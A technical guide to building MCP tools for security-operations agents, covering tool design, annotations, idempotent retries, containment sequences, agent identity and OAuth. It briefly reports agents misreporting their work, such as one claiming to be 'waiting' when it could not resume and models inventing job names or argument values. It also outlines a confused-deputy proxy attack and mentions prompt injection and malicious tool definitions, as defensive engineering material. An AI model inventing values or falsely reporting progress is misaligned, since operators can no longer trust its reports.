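Security tool catalogs often mix broad and narrow tools. *LEGION* (2026), a benchmark for investigation agents, includes a broad tool, `splunk_run_query`, that runs any SQL query across ten tables of events. It also includes a narrower tool, `splunk_search_app_events`, that searches application activity with named filters such as the employee and the time range. An agent can use the broad tool to answer questions that nobody foresaw, but it has to write a correct query, and a reviewer has to read that query to see what the agent searched. The narrow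 tool is easier to call and to check, but a company needs many tools like it to handle the same range of questions.

Salesforce's *General Best Practices* says a tool should return something the agent can reason about without calling another tool first. Tools that copy an existing API one request at a time often don't do this, because many APIs require requests in a fixed order that the model hasn't been given. For example, a device lookup that returns only an internal number is less useful than one that also returns the owner and the isolation status. A tool can also combine too many actions. If one call isolates the laptop, resets the password and blocks the domain, the agent can't stop after the first step fails. Salesforce recommends putting multi-step processes with their own decision logic into a workflow that the agent can start, much like a SOAR playbook.

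Splitting everything into narrow tools makes the catalog longer, and models choose tools less accurately from long catalogs. In *Scalable LLM Agent Tool Access in the Cloud*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3.6-plus on ToolBench, a public benchmark. The model chose the right tool 92.4% of the time from a list of 15 tools and 78.2% from a list of 640. In a related measurement, the share of cases in which a model called no tool rose from 8% to 19% as the list grew.

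The usual remedy is to search the catalog first and show the model only the likely candidates. Across 3,616 Alibaba Cloud tools, Li and colleagues' search included the right tool among 15 candidates 98.2% of the time, but the model selected it in only 81.6% of cases. Most errors therefore came from the model's choice among a few similar tools, and clearer names and descriptions might prevent some of them. The search also did poorly on requests that contained little more than an identifier, and such requests are common in a SOC.

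Filtering the tool list can help an agent choose the right tool, but it can also leave out the one the agent needs. In *TRACER* (2026), three of four models selected tools better when shown 5 of 128 tools than when shown all of them, and GPT-5.4 gained 4.7 points. On a banking benchmark, however, GPT-5.4 and Grok-4 did better with the full list.

None of these large-catalog measurements used security tools. Li and colleagues' cloud tests covered networking and computing. They note that Alibaba's Security Center alone needs more than 921 tools, too many to fit in the context window of any model they examined. *SIR-Bench* (2026) tested security work, and its agent used every tool the evaluators expected in each type of investigation. But the agent had only a small set of tools, and the score didn't penalize unnecessary calls. Newer models may also lose less accuracy with long tool lists.

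An agent that responds to phishing could combine the narrow containment tools described earlier with a few narrow lookup tools and one broad query tool for unexpected questions. This keeps the tool list short. Because each containment action has its own tool, the log shows which action the agent took, and the company can remove one action without affecting the others.

### Free text or fixed values

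A fixed list of values prevents many misunderstandings. If `block_domain` takes a number called `duration`, the model may send 60 for 60 minutes to a firewall that counts in seconds. A schema that allows only `1h`, `24h` and `7d` makes the unit part of the value. For times, the schema can require a UTC offset, such as the `+01:00` that was missing from the Berlin search. Engineers should check for the offset with a pattern or their own code, because many JSON Schema validators don't enforce the `format` keyword.

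Model Context Protocol (2026) now lets tool schemas use any keyword from the 2020-12 version of JSON Schema, including those for conditional rules. For example, the schema for a domain-blocking tool can require an expiry time unless the block is permanent. Such rules catch inconsistent arguments, but they can't verify that the domain belongs to an attacker.

Fixed lists cause their own errors when no value fits. An agent that must close a case as either "malicious" or "not malicious" will pick one even if the evidence is unclear, so the list needs a value such as "undetermined". Search queries and ticket notes still need free text. Required arguments can also lead an agent to supply a wrong value. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of agent failures, describes a study in which models tended to invent plausible values for missing information when they should have asked for it. A tool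 should therefore require only what the agent already has or can look up, and its description should include where to find each value.

### Replies for "no result" and "partial result"

An empty search result can mean that nothing happened, that the search covered the wrong hours, or that the company doesn't collect the relevant logs. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) tested five types of agent on 1,247 alerts, 225 of which came from attacks, and let them search a live SIEM through MCP. When the searches found no surrounding activity, four of the five types dismissed at least 88% of the attack alerts. Nearly all the attack alerts came from two rules about web-server errors, so the rate may differ for other attacks, but agents could mistake an empty search result for proof of safety with any kind of alert.

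A tool can make this mistake less likely by returning the coverage of the search along with the records:

```json
{
  "status": "partial",
  "returned": 100,
  "total_matches": 340,
  "searched_from": "2026-12-04T13:00:00Z",
  "searched_to": "2026-12-04T15:00:00Z",
  "sources_missing": ["vpn_logs"],
  "next_cursor": "c_81f0"
}
```

For an empty search, the status would be `no_records` and the other fields would still show what the search covered. A timeout needs a different status, since the search may not have finished. The agent may ignore these fields, so the surrounding code should also keep an alert open while a required search is partial or a source is missing. Tsegai and colleagues didn't test this reply format, and how much it would help is unknown.

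The model also has to receive the status. An MCP server can return a result as text, structured data or both, which has confused developers and led to inconsistent software, according to the project's November roadmap. The project plans to redesign this part of the protocol. Until then, an engineer should check which form of the result the client passes to the model and make sure it includes the status.

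### Name collisions and definitions that change

Clashing tool names are most dangerous for containment. A company might run one EDR server for testing and another for production, each with a tool called `isolate_device`. If the client merges the servers' tool lists without distinguishing the two tools, a test can take a real laptop offline, or the agent can call the test tool for a compromised laptop and leave it connected. The NSA also warns that attackers can exploit name collisions to have their own tool run in place of a trusted one.

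Model Context Protocol recommends adding a server identifier to each tool's name. The name a server reports for itself is unsuitable as the identifier because two servers can report the same one. The company should assign its own prefixes, such as `edr_prod` in `edr_prod.isolate_device`, and log the prefixed name with the server's address.

Definitions can also change after a reviewer has approved them. A server may notify clients that its tool list has changed, but the notification doesn't describe the change. The NSA notes that a trusted server can often gain new capabilities or access to new data without anyone approving them. Changes can cause problems even when they aren't hostile. For example, if a vendor lowers a search tool's default limit from 1,000 records to 100, an agent that worked last week may start missing sign-ins.

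To catch such changes, a gateway can store a fingerprint of each approved definition, covering its name, description, schemas and annotations. If the current definition doesn't match the fingerprint, the gateway blocks the tool until a reviewer has read the changes. The same check helps against malicious tool descriptions, which a later section covers. The check can't detect a change in the server's code that leaves the definition the same, so the company also needs to rerun a few known calls after each update and compare the results.

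### MCP's four tool annotations

A server can attach four true-or-false hints, called annotations, to each tool. The client can use them to decide how to treat a call.

| Annotation | Meaning if true | Default | Possible use by a client |
|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool doesn't modify its environment | False | Skip the confirmation prompt |
| `destructiveHint` | The tool may make destructive changes, not only additive ones | True | Show a warning |
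| `idempotentHint` | Repeating a call with the same arguments has no additional effect | False | Repeat the call after a failure |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool may interact with external entities | True | Check the output for untrusted text |

If a server provides no annotations, the client should assume that a tool can make destructive changes, isn't safe to repeat and may reach outside systems. Salesforce points out that a log search without `readOnlyHint` may therefore trigger needless confirmation prompts. The hints about destructive changes and safe repetition matter only for tools that change something.

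The hints are too coarse to fully describe the actions in the phishing case. A password reset isn't idempotent if each call creates a new temporary password. Blocking a domain adds a firewall rule, so a vendor could reasonably call it additive and set `destructiveHint` to false, even though the block might cut several departments off from their files. A log search stays inside the company's systems, but its results can contain text that an attacker wrote. No hint covers actions that are reversible but disruptive, such as isolating a laptop.

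The larger problem is that the server's developer writes the annotations and nothing in MCP verifies them, so a tool labeled read-only can still delete files. Under the specification, clients should therefore not base decisions about tool use on annotations from untrusted servers. When the maintainers discussed the original proposal, MCP's co-creator Justin Spahr-Summers asked what use a client could make of a hint it can't trust. Another participant, Basil Hosmer, argued that clients should ignore such annotations entirely.

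In a March 2026 blog post, the Model Context Protocol maintainers argued that the hints are still useful. A company that runs its own servers has good reason to trust their annotations and can use them to decide which calls need confirmation. A policy engine (software that applies a company's rules to each call) can combine hints with other evidence, so an occasional wrong hint needn't cause harm. The maintainers agree that annotations enforce nothing, and they recommend network controls or sandboxing (running a tool in a restricted environment) where a company needs a guarantee. They also report that many servers provide no annotations and that clients differ in how strictly they apply the defaults.

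The objection is decisive for containment, so a company should keep its own list of which tools change state and limit the agent's credentials accordingly. It can then use a server's hints to tighten a rule, but never to loosen one. If a vendor labels a tool destructive but the company has listed it as read-only, someone should investigate before the agent uses it again.

Several proposals would extend the annotations. Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter*, which set up a discussion group in April 2026, lists drafts on trust and sensitivity labels, on a broader set of annotations and on checks that run before a call. The group is also discussing whether annotations should be able to change between calls and whether tool results should have them too, but it can only make recommendations. In late November, Model Context Protocol listed none of these drafts among its accepted or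 final proposals, and the next release of the specification is due on March 30, 2027. In the meantime, a company can put its own labels, such as "reversible but disruptive", in a tool's `_meta` field. The company's gateway can act on these labels, but off-the-shelf clients will ignore them.

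## Handling timeouts, repeated calls and half-finished changes

Suppose the agent calls `isolate_device` with the correct arguments for a compromised laptop, but the connection to the MCP server drops after thirty seconds without a reply. If the agent assumes the call failed and retries, it may make the same change twice. If it assumes the call worked, the laptop may stay online while the ticket lists it as contained.

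### Why a missing reply settles nothing

At least four different events look the same to the client:

| What happened | Is the laptop isolated? | What the client receives |
|---|---|---|
| The network lost the request | No | Nothing |
| The server crashed before it contacted the EDR system | No | Nothing |
| The EDR system is still working on the request | Not yet | Nothing |
| The EDR system isolated the laptop, and the network lost the reply | Yes | Nothing |

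An engineer can choose between two simple policies. With at-most-once execution, the client sends the request once and never repeats it, so the action runs once or not at all. With at-least-once execution, the client repeats the request until it gets a reply, so the action may run several times. Adding acknowledgments doesn't avoid this choice, because the network can lose them too.

At-least-once delivery is fine for a log search. For containment, neither at-least-once nor at-most-once delivery is good enough alone, so engineers usually let the client retry the request and have the receiver detect and discard duplicates.

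Giving up on a call doesn't always stop it either. Model Context Protocol's *Cancellation* (2026) recommends a timeout for every request. When the time runs out, a client that uses the web connection closes the response stream, and the server must treat this as a cancellation. But the server may ignore the cancellation if it has already finished the work or can't stop it. The protocol also forbids the server to send any more messages about that request after the disconnect. So if a client times out just before the server finishes isolating a laptop, the client won't receive confirmation that the laptop is isolated.

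### MCP's rule for broken connections

MCP's maintainers removed the option of resuming a broken reply because the server had to remember each request after its connection failed, which conflicted with the new stateless design, as Model Context Protocol explains in the proposal for the change. Under the current rule, a broken stream loses the request, and the client must send it again as a new request with a new request ID (Model Context Protocol). For the laptop, the server's log might look like this:

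```text
14:22:07  id=17  isolate_device  d-7c19e2  stream broke before the reply
14:22:40  id=18  isolate_device  d-7c19e2  result: success
```

Nothing in request 18 connects it to request 17. The ID only lets the client match a reply to its request. The server can't identify a repeat by its arguments either, because two identical calls may both be intentional. Two phishing alerts about the same employee, for example, may need two tickets with the same title. And if the model itself retries and rewords the ticket, the copy no longer matches the original. To recognize a repeat, the server needs an identifier that stays the same across attempts, and the core protocol doesn't have one.

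The NSA pointed out this gap in May 2026, two months before the revision. Its guide notes that idempotency "is not directly enforced by MCP" and that responsibility falls to the client side, where developers may overlook it. The gap matters more now that resending the call is the standard way to recover from a broken stream. For this reason, *MCP went stateless*, by Amazon Web Services (AWS), tells operators to make their tools idempotent. Setting the `idempotentHint` annotation does not make a tool idempotent.

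There is still no standard identifier for repeated calls. In March 2026, the draft change *wip* (MarlzRana, 2026) proposed adding an `idempotencyKey` field to tool calls in one of the development kits for the Model Context Protocol (MCP). A maintainer closed it the same day because the kit can't include fields that the specification lacks, and said the project had left such keys for a later proposal. In late November, no title on MCP's list of proposals mentioned them.

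Repeated calls are also more common than they appear in the log above, because several layers of software retry independently. *The Idempotency Key Your Agent Never Sent* (2026), a post on the personal blog tianpan.co, lists the HTTP client, the agent framework, the orchestration layer and the model as layers that retry. If each of the first three makes up to three attempts, one decision by the model can lead to 27 requests.

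### Three repeats with different consequences

A laptop that is isolated twice stays isolated, but the reply to the second call can confuse an agent. According to Microsoft's *Release device from isolation API*, repeated calls to release the same device return either "pending machine action" or an HTTP 400 error with the message "Action is already in progress". An agent that treats every 400 as a failure would report that the release had failed while the release was still underway.

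If an agent opens the same ticket twice, two analysts may investigate the same phishing message, or an analyst may close one ticket while the duplicate stays open and keeps triggering reminders.

The worst of the three cases involves a late copy:

```text
14:22:07  attempt 1 leaves the agent and gets stuck in a gateway
14:22:40  attempt 2 arrives, and the EDR system isolates the laptop
15:10:00  an analyst finds the laptop clean and releases it
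15:12:30  attempt 1 arrives, and the EDR system isolates the laptop again
```

Isolating a device is idempotent in the usual sense, but repeating the call can still cause harm. If an agent repeats it after someone has released the device, the employee loses network access a second time, even though nobody wants the device isolated anymore. Repeating a call is safe only if nobody has changed the system since the first call.

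Three extra arguments deal with these cases. The tool's schema has to allow them, and ordinary code fills them in so that the model can't get them wrong:

```json
{
  "name": "isolate_device",
  "arguments": {
    "device_id": "d-7c19e2",
    "alert_id": "A-1093",
    "idempotency_key": "k-8f3e21",
    "not_after": "2026-12-04T14:32:00+01:00",
    "expected_version": 7
  }
}
```

An idempotency key identifies one intended action across all attempts to carry it out. The server must refuse the request after its expiry time, `not_after`. `expected_version` is a number that goes up whenever someone changes the laptop's isolation status, and the server refuses the request if the number has changed since the agent read it.

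| Case | Idempotency key | Expiry time | Version check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolating twice | Returns the original result | Rarely matters, since the repeat usually follows quickly | Refuses the repeat, so the agent has to read the status to learn that the laptop is isolated |
| Opening a ticket twice | Returns the number of the existing ticket | Stops only very late copies | Doesn't help, because a new ticket has no earlier version |
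| Isolating after a release | Works if the server still has the key on record | Refuses the copy at 15:12, forty minutes after it expired | Refuses the copy because the release changed the version |

### Making idempotency keys work

Munjal's slides for an MCP developer summit give the usual rules for these keys. The caller creates the key before its first attempt and uses it for every retry. The server stores the result under the key and, if a call with the same key arrives later, returns that result without running the action again. It also saves the key and the action's effect in one database transaction, so that a crash can't leave one without the other.

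A company can't follow the last rule when containing a laptop, because the key is in its own database while the laptop's status is in the EDR vendor's system. Instead, its server can record the key as "started" before contacting the EDR system and as "done" afterward. If a repeated request arrives while the key is still marked "started", the server should look for the original request in the EDR system before sending another. Microsoft's isolation API accepts a comment with each request, so a server could put the key there to make the original easy to find.

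The tool wrapper should create the idempotency key, not the model, as tianpan.co's *The Idempotency Key Your Agent Forgot to Send* (2026) recommends. The wrapper is the ordinary code between the model's decision and the actual change. It handles every call the same way, whereas the model can't tell whether a connection dropped before or after the action ran.

The wrapper should create a new key for each new decision, and reuse the existing key if the model repeats a call whose outcome is still unknown. A key built from just the alert, the action and the device, such as `A-1093:isolate:d-7c19e2`, can't distinguish a new decision from a repeated call. If the analyst releases the laptop and the agent then finds more malware on it, the new isolation would have the old key, so the server would return the stored success without isolating the laptop.

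The broader key works better for tickets. A company that wants one ticket per alert can use the alert number as the key, which also catches duplicate tickets that the model has reworded.

The server has to keep each key for longer than the slowest copy could take to arrive, and it should reject a known key that comes with different arguments. After a timeout, the client can then proceed as follows:

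1. It reads the laptop's status and its pending actions from the EDR system.
2. If the laptop is isolated, it records that the reply got lost and continues.
3. If an isolation request is pending, it waits for that request.
4. If neither is true, it repeats the call with the same key, because the original may still arrive.

MCP's rule sets no deadline for sending a request again, so there is time for the first three steps.

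### Requests that wait for a sleeping laptop

A request can also take effect late without being repeated, because many EDR systems queue isolation requests for offline laptops. *Microsoft Defender for Endpoint Isolation Requests Fail*, by the security company Red Canary, describes a customer who requested isolation for an offline computer with a threat on it. The computer reconnected more than three days later and was not isolated. Microsoft's product stops trying after three days, by design, so that old requests don't pile up for months. Red Canary notes that other EDR products keep the request indefinitely and isolate the computer as soon as it reconnects.

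With a three-day limit, an agent's Friday report that the laptop is isolated may be wrong by Tuesday. Without a limit, a laptop that an analyst cleared weeks ago may lose its connection when its owner returns from leave. An idempotency key can't help with either problem, because each involves only one request.

The company's server should therefore keep a list of pending actions and check them when a case closes. If an analyst decides that the laptop is clean, the server should cancel the pending isolation. Microsoft's *Cancel machine action API* allows this until the action completes, fails or is canceled. Once the isolation is complete, the laptop can only go back online if it is released.

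### A stale check and the AWS outage of October 2025

A version check works only if nothing can change between the check and the action. The best-documented recent failure of this kind is the AWS outage of October 19 and 20, 2025. It involved ordinary automation rather than an AI agent or a security response, but the sequence of events closely resembles the late isolation of the laptop.

AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes software that maintains DNS records (the entries that translate a service's name into network addresses) for the DynamoDB database service. One component writes plans that list the current addresses, and three independent copies of another component apply the plans. Before starting, each copy checks once that its plan is newer than the one in use.

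On October 19, one copy passed this check and then ran into unusual delays. Meanwhile, another copy applied a much newer plan and started deleting old ones. The slow copy then overwrote the new plan with its old one, because its check was out of date by then. The cleanup deleted that old plan, which was now the active one, and left the main DynamoDB endpoint in the region with no IP addresses. The automation couldn't repair this, so engineers had to step in. They restored the DNS records after about two and a half hours, but the effects on other services lasted until the following afternoon.

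For the laptop, the EDR system would have to compare the version at the moment it changes the status. HTTP has a standard header for such conditions, `If-Match`, but it works only if the vendor's API supports it. If the company's own server does the comparison, an analyst could release the laptop in the EDR console after the server checks but before its request arrives. Checking immediately before sending the request shortens this gap but can't eliminate it.

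During the same outage, an automatic response removed healthy equipment. AWS's load balancers, which spread traffic across servers, check the health of their equipment and take failing parts out of service. During the recovery, new servers entered service before their network settings had reached them, so health checks failed on parts that were working. The automation repeatedly removed these parts from service and returned them. Engineers restored the healthy capacity by turning off one layer of the automation, the failover between data center zones.

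AWS decided to limit how much capacity one load balancer can remove when health checks fail. A company can likewise limit how many devices its security agent may isolate in an hour, since a faulty detection rule could lead the agent to isolate healthy laptops. The limit should be in the server's code because an agent that misreads one alert will probably misread similar ones.

### Slow operations and the Tasks extension

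The Tasks extension gives slow calls a reference that survives a broken connection. A client declares in each request that it supports the extension, and the server decides whether to answer with an ordinary result or a task. For a sleeping laptop, the reply could be:

```json
{
  "resultType": "task",
  "taskId": "786512e2-9e0d-44bd-8f29-789f320fe840",
  "status": "working",
  "statusMessage": "Waiting for LT-4471 to reconnect",
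  "createdAt": "2026-12-04T13:22:09Z",
  "lastUpdatedAt": "2026-12-04T13:22:09Z",
  "ttlMs": 345600000,
  "pollIntervalMs": 120000
}
```

The client then sends `tasks/get` requests with the task ID, every two minutes in this example, until the status is `completed`, `failed` or `cancelled`. A fifth status, `input_required`, means that the server needs a response from the client to continue. Model Context Protocol requires the server to store the task before it returns the ID, and recommends that the client save the ID so that it can resume after a crash. The server may delete the task once the time in `ttlMs` has passed. That time is four days here, longer than Microsoft's three-day limit, so the client can still detect that an isolation request expired.

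Ordinary code can do all of this checking. The original proposal, *Tasks* (Bansal and Chang, 2025), describes what happened at Amazon when teams left the checking to the model. One agent called the status tool once, ended its turn and claimed to be "waiting", although it couldn't resume until a user wrote to it again. In another team's system, the model made up job names if it hadn't listed the real ones first.

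The extension doesn't make the initial call safe to retry. Bansal and Chang had tried to solve this by having the client choose the task ID, so that it could repeat a request that timed out and the server would reject the duplicate. They warned that if the server chose the ID, a client whose connection failed couldn't know whether the task existed and would have no safe way to retry. By the November 2025 revision, however, the Model Context Protocol specification had the receiver of a request generate the ID, and the current extension also leaves it to the server. The client can't use that ID until it arrives, so the initial call still needs an idempotency key.

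An agent can also misread the status names. A task is marked `completed` even if its result has `isError` set to true, for example because the EDR system refused an isolation request, while `failed` is used only for protocol errors. With `tasks/cancel`, the client only requests a stop, and the task may still finish normally after the server acknowledges the request. The client has to read the result inside the task before it reports anything to the agent.

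### Rate limits and retries that make things worse

Security products limit how often a program may call them. Microsoft's *Get machineAction API*, which returns the state of one requested action, allows 100 calls a minute and 1,500 an hour. The hourly limit is tighter, averaging 25 calls a minute. During a large incident with 50 laptops waiting to be isolated, a server could check each one only every two minutes. If it checked each laptop every thirty seconds, the fastest rate the per-minute limit allows, it would use up the hourly allowance in fifteen minutes and be unable to check any laptop for the rest of the hour.

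A rate-limit refusal is easier to handle than a timeout because the product has normally not run the call, so the client can wait and send it again. But when one tool call triggers several API requests, the product may have accepted the first two before refusing the third.

Retrying too quickly can also prolong an outage. After AWS had restored DynamoDB, the system that manages AWS's physical servers tried to reconnect to all of them at once. There were so many servers that attempts timed out before finishing, and every timeout added another attempt to the queue. Engineers had to hold back new work and restart machines selectively before the backlog cleared, about three hours after the original fault was fixed.

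The usual precautions are to wait longer after each failed attempt, add a random delay so that many clients don't retry at the same moment, and stop after a fixed number of attempts. Engineers should enable retries in only one layer. If log searches and containment actions share a request limit, the company should reserve part of it for containment. Otherwise an agent that runs hundreds of searches could use up the limit and be unable to isolate anything.

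### Sequences that stop halfway

Securing an account usually takes several calls, and any of them can fail. Suppose the agent resets the employee's password, but the next call, which should end all signed-in sessions, times out. The attacker's session stays open, and the account looks safer than it is because anyone who checks will see that the password was recently reset.

The order of the steps determines how much damage an interruption does. If the agent stops after ending the sessions but before resetting the password, the attacker can sign in again with the stolen password. If it resets the password first and then stops, the attacker keeps the open session. It is safer to disable the account first, then reset the password, end the sessions, and enable the account again only after confirming that the reset and the sign-out both worked. If the agent stops right after disabling the account,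 the employee can't work, but the attacker can't start a new session. Existing sessions may still continue for a while, since some applications check an account's status only at sign-in or when a credential expires.

One suspicious click shouldn't disable an account that runs a hospital's scheduling system, so the company needs to decide in advance which accounts may go through the strict sequence.

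The record of finished steps should be stored in a database, not only in the model's context window. A long investigation can exceed that window, and a crash can end the agent's run. With the stored record, a new run can resume at the failed step, using the same idempotency key.

### Undoing a change

A database can cancel a half-finished transaction as if it had never happened. Security systems from different vendors share no such mechanism, so software has to counteract the old change with a new one, called a compensating action.

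| Change | Compensating action | What it can't restore |
|---|---|---|
| Isolate a laptop | Release it | Lost working time and interrupted file transfers |
| Block a domain | Remove the firewall rule | Connections that failed during the block |
| Disable an account | Enable it | Automatic jobs that failed under that account |
| Open a ticket | Close it as a duplicate | Notifications that people have already received |
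| Reset a password | None, apart from issuing another new password | The old password, which the attacker may know |
| End signed-in sessions | None, since users have to sign in again | Unsaved work |

When a containment sequence fails partway, the agent should usually keep the steps that worked, retry the one that failed and call an analyst if it still fails. If the agent isolates the laptop and then can't reset the password, releasing the laptop would put a compromised machine back on the network. Many business systems normally do undo the earlier steps, as when a travel site cancels the flight because it can't book the hotel. In containment, undoing makes sense when the evidence changes, for example when the agent discovers that it isolated the payroll laptop by mistake.

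The agent should undo only its own changes. Suppose a domain was already on the firewall's blocklist because of an earlier attack, so the agent's call to block it succeeds without changing anything. If the agent later removes the block, it removes protection that someone else put there. The tool can prevent this by returning whether the call changed anything and by storing the previous state along with the idempotency key.

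### Reading the state back before reporting success

A successful reply often confirms only that a system has accepted the request. When a program asks Microsoft's EDR product to isolate a device, the product replies `201 Created` with a record of the action. `Created` refers to the record, and the device may still be online. The program has to retrieve the record later by its ID to learn the outcome.

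An action can finish without succeeding. Elastic's *Isolate an endpoint* describes a record with separate fields for when the action completed, whether it succeeded and whether someone canceled it. A tool that checks only for a completion time would treat a failed isolation as a success.

The action's record also leaves out later changes. If an analyst released the laptop five minutes ago, the record still shows a successful isolation, so the agent should read the laptop's current status as well. For an important machine, it can also search the logs for new connections, since an isolated laptop should have none except to the EDR system. It is harder to confirm that a session has ended, because there may be no single status to read. Often the best evidence is that the old session shows no further activity, which takes time to establish.

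Status information can lag behind the change by seconds or minutes. An agent that reads too early may find the laptop online and isolate it again, so the software should check repeatedly until a deadline. If there is still no confirmation, the ticket should record that:

```text
Isolate LT-4471 (d-7c19e2)     confirmed 14:24, current status: isolated
Reset password, employee7      confirmed 14:25
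End sessions, employee7        UNCONFIRMED, timed out 14:26, analyst called 14:31
```

Ordinary code should write these lines from the values it has read. The model can add an explanation, but it shouldn't be able to change "unconfirmed" to "done".

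## Giving the agent an identity and limited permissions

The ticket from the phishing case records which steps took effect, but not whose authority the agent used. The agent sends a credential with every call to a security system, and that credential determines what the agent can do and which name appears in the system's audit log.

### Whose account the agent uses

The easiest arrangement is to give the agent the same permissions as the analyst who starts it. With a senior analyst's permissions, the agent may be able to delete detection rules, although the phishing case needs only six narrow operations. The EDR log records that `analyst3` isolated the laptop whether the analyst or the agent did it, so an investigator can't tell which of them was responsible for a false containment.

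If the agent has its own account, such as `soc-agent`, the company can grant it only the operations it needs, and the log separates its actions from people's. But every analyst who uses the agent gets the same powers through it. A junior analyst who isn't allowed to isolate servers can ask the agent to do it, and the log won't show who asked.

The third option is an account of the agent's own that acts on behalf of a named person. The credential contains both identities, and the server allows a call only if both the agent and the person may make it. The log can then show both names. This takes more work, because the identity system has to issue such credentials and each security product has to record the second name. It also requires a person for the agent to act for, and there may be none when an alert starts the agent overnight. The company could put the on-call analyst's name on every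 call, but the log would then attribute those calls to someone who knew nothing about them. It's more honest to let the agent investigate under its own account and to require a named analyst for containment.

Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in the concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, proposed a project on agent identity and permissions at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They list security agents as a possible use case and rate the risk as elevated because security data is sensitive. They also ask how to give an agent the least privilege it needs when nobody can fully predict its actions. This is easier than it sounds in a SOC, because investigations, though unpredictable, mostly need read access, and a company can list the few containment actions in advance.

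NIST has continued the topic in a blog series. In August, Fisher (2026) argued in *Back to the Future* that agents need a strong identity foundation. Booth (2026) followed in October with *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*.

### An access token on its way to the EDR server

For remote servers, MCP builds on OAuth, a standard for giving a program limited access to a service without handing over a password. An authorization server, often part of the company's identity system, issues access tokens, and the MCP server checks them. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) sets out the flow. In the phishing case, with an analyst at the keyboard, it goes like this:

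1. The agent's client calls the EDR server without a token. The server refuses with HTTP status 401, and its reply contains the address of its metadata and the scope the client needs, here `edr:read`.
2. The client reads the metadata, finds the authorization server and records that server's identifier, called the issuer.
3. The client opens a browser page where the analyst signs in and agrees. The request includes the EDR server's address in a field called `resource`, and a hash of a one-time secret.
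4. The browser returns an authorization code. The client checks the issuer, then exchanges the code and the secret for an access token. A thief who intercepts the code can't use it without the secret.
5. The client attaches the token to a header of every request. It must never put the token in the web address.

MCP doesn't fix what a token looks like inside. A readable one could contain this:

```json
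{
  "iss": "https://login.example.com",
  "sub": "analyst3",
  "act": { "sub": "soc-agent" },
  "aud": "https://edr-mcp.example.com",
  "scope": "edr:read",
  "iat": 1796390400,
  "exp": 1796391300
}
```

The `sub` field identifies the person, and the `act` field identifies the agent acting for them. This convention comes from an OAuth extension for delegation. The last two fields limit the token to fifteen minutes, from 14:20 to 14:35 Berlin time.

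The agent can now look up the laptop. When it calls `isolate_device`, the server verifies that the token comes from the right issuer, names this server as its audience and hasn't expired. Then it compares the scope with the tool and refuses:

```http
HTTP/1.1 403 Forbidden
WWW-Authenticate: Bearer error="insufficient_scope",
                  scope="edr:isolate",
                  resource_metadata="https://edr-mcp.example.com/.well-known/oauth-protected-resource"
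```

The client returns to the authorization server to request a token with both scopes, a step the specification calls step-up authorization. A client acting for itself, with no user present, may give up instead. For an agent working alone at night, giving up and calling an analyst is the better choice.

Even with the new token, the agent can make a wrong call, because the `edr:isolate` scope permits isolating any device, including the payroll laptop. The common mistakes listed in Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* include accepting the scopes in a token without any authorization logic in the server. Comparing the device with alert A-1093 is an example of such logic.

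### Scope, audience, expiry and revocation

Scopes limit what a stolen or misused token can do, but two of MCP's rules can widen a token's scopes without anyone noticing. If the server's first refusal doesn't name a scope, the client requests every scope in the server's metadata, including `edr:admin` if it's listed there. When the client later requests an additional scope, known as a step-up, it should also request its earlier scopes so that it doesn't lose access it still needs. An agent that runs all day therefore tends to accumulate permissions. A company can avoid this by using a separate token for containment and discarding it after the action.

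A token's audience limits where it works. The EDR server must reject a token issued for the SIEM server, even if the same analyst approved both. This requires the authorization server to act on the `resource` field. Clients must send the field whether or not the authorization server supports it, so its presence in a request doesn't show that the authorization server used it. An evaluator can test the restriction by sending a valid SIEM token to the EDR server and checking that it is rejected.

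Expiry limits how long a thief can use a token. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) recommends short-lived tokens but doesn't specify a lifetime. If tokens last fifteen minutes, a task that waits four days for a sleeping laptop needs hundreds of them. The client can get new access tokens with a refresh token, which is a longer-lived credential. Refresh tokens need the most careful storage. If a client can't keep a secret, as is usual for a desktop program, the authorization server must replace its refresh token regularly.

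Revocation means canceling a token before it expires. A server that checks only a token's signature and dates will still accept it after it has been revoked. If someone disables `soc-agent` at 14:25, a token with the `edr:isolate` scope that expires at 14:35 can still be used to isolate laptops for ten minutes. The server could instead check each token with the authorization server before a state-changing call. It would then reject revoked tokens, but containment calls would fail while the authorization server is down. In September, NIST (2026) finalized guidelines on protecting tokens from exposure, which apply to agents' tokens as much as to people's.

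### How a server becomes a confused deputy

A confused deputy is a highly privileged program that someone without those privileges induces to use them. One example is the agent that isolates a server for a junior analyst. MCP servers are prone to this problem because they often hold stronger credentials than their callers. A company's own MCP server for EDR, for example, needs a credential for the vendor's API, and that credential may cover every computer in the company. If the server doesn't check who is calling, anyone who can connect to it gets the same access. Wiz's *The risk hiding behind exposed MCP servers* describes servers like this on the open internet, which require no authentication but use stored credentials to connect to the systems behind them.

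MCP forbids token passthrough, in which a server forwards the agent's token to the vendor's API instead of using a credential of its own. A server must accept only tokens issued for it, and it needs a separate token for any API it calls. Passthrough requires a token that several services accept. If one token works for ticketing, EDR and identity management, an attacker who breaks into the ticketing server, probably the least protected of the three, can collect tokens there and use them to reset passwords. The attacker's calls would appear in the EDR log as the agent's. The attacker can also avoid the MCP server's rate limits and checks by calling the API directly.

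A subtler attack exploits a proxy, an MCP server that connects many clients to an outside service under one fixed identity. Take a proxy in front of a log service:

1. An analyst connects the agent through the proxy and approves the access. The log service sets a browser cookie so that it needn't ask again.
2. An attacker registers a new client with the proxy, which requires nobody's approval, and gives the attacker's own website as the return address.
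3. The attacker sends the analyst a link. The log service recognizes the cookie and the proxy's identity, and it skips the consent page.
4. The proxy sends an authorization code to the attacker's website. The attacker exchanges it for a token and reads the logs as the analyst.

To prevent this, the proxy must ask the analyst to approve each new client separately, showing the client's name, the access it requests and its redirect URI. An agent can also become a confused deputy through prompt injection, even when the token system has no flaws.

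### MCP authorization from 2024 to July 2026

*A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traces how the rules developed up to 2025. The last row of the table comes from the protocol's list of changes.

| Revision | Authorization for remote servers |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | No mandatory authentication |
| March 2025 | OAuth 2.1 becomes the framework, and servers should let clients register themselves |
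| June 2025 | Clients name the target server in `resource`, and servers must check the audience |
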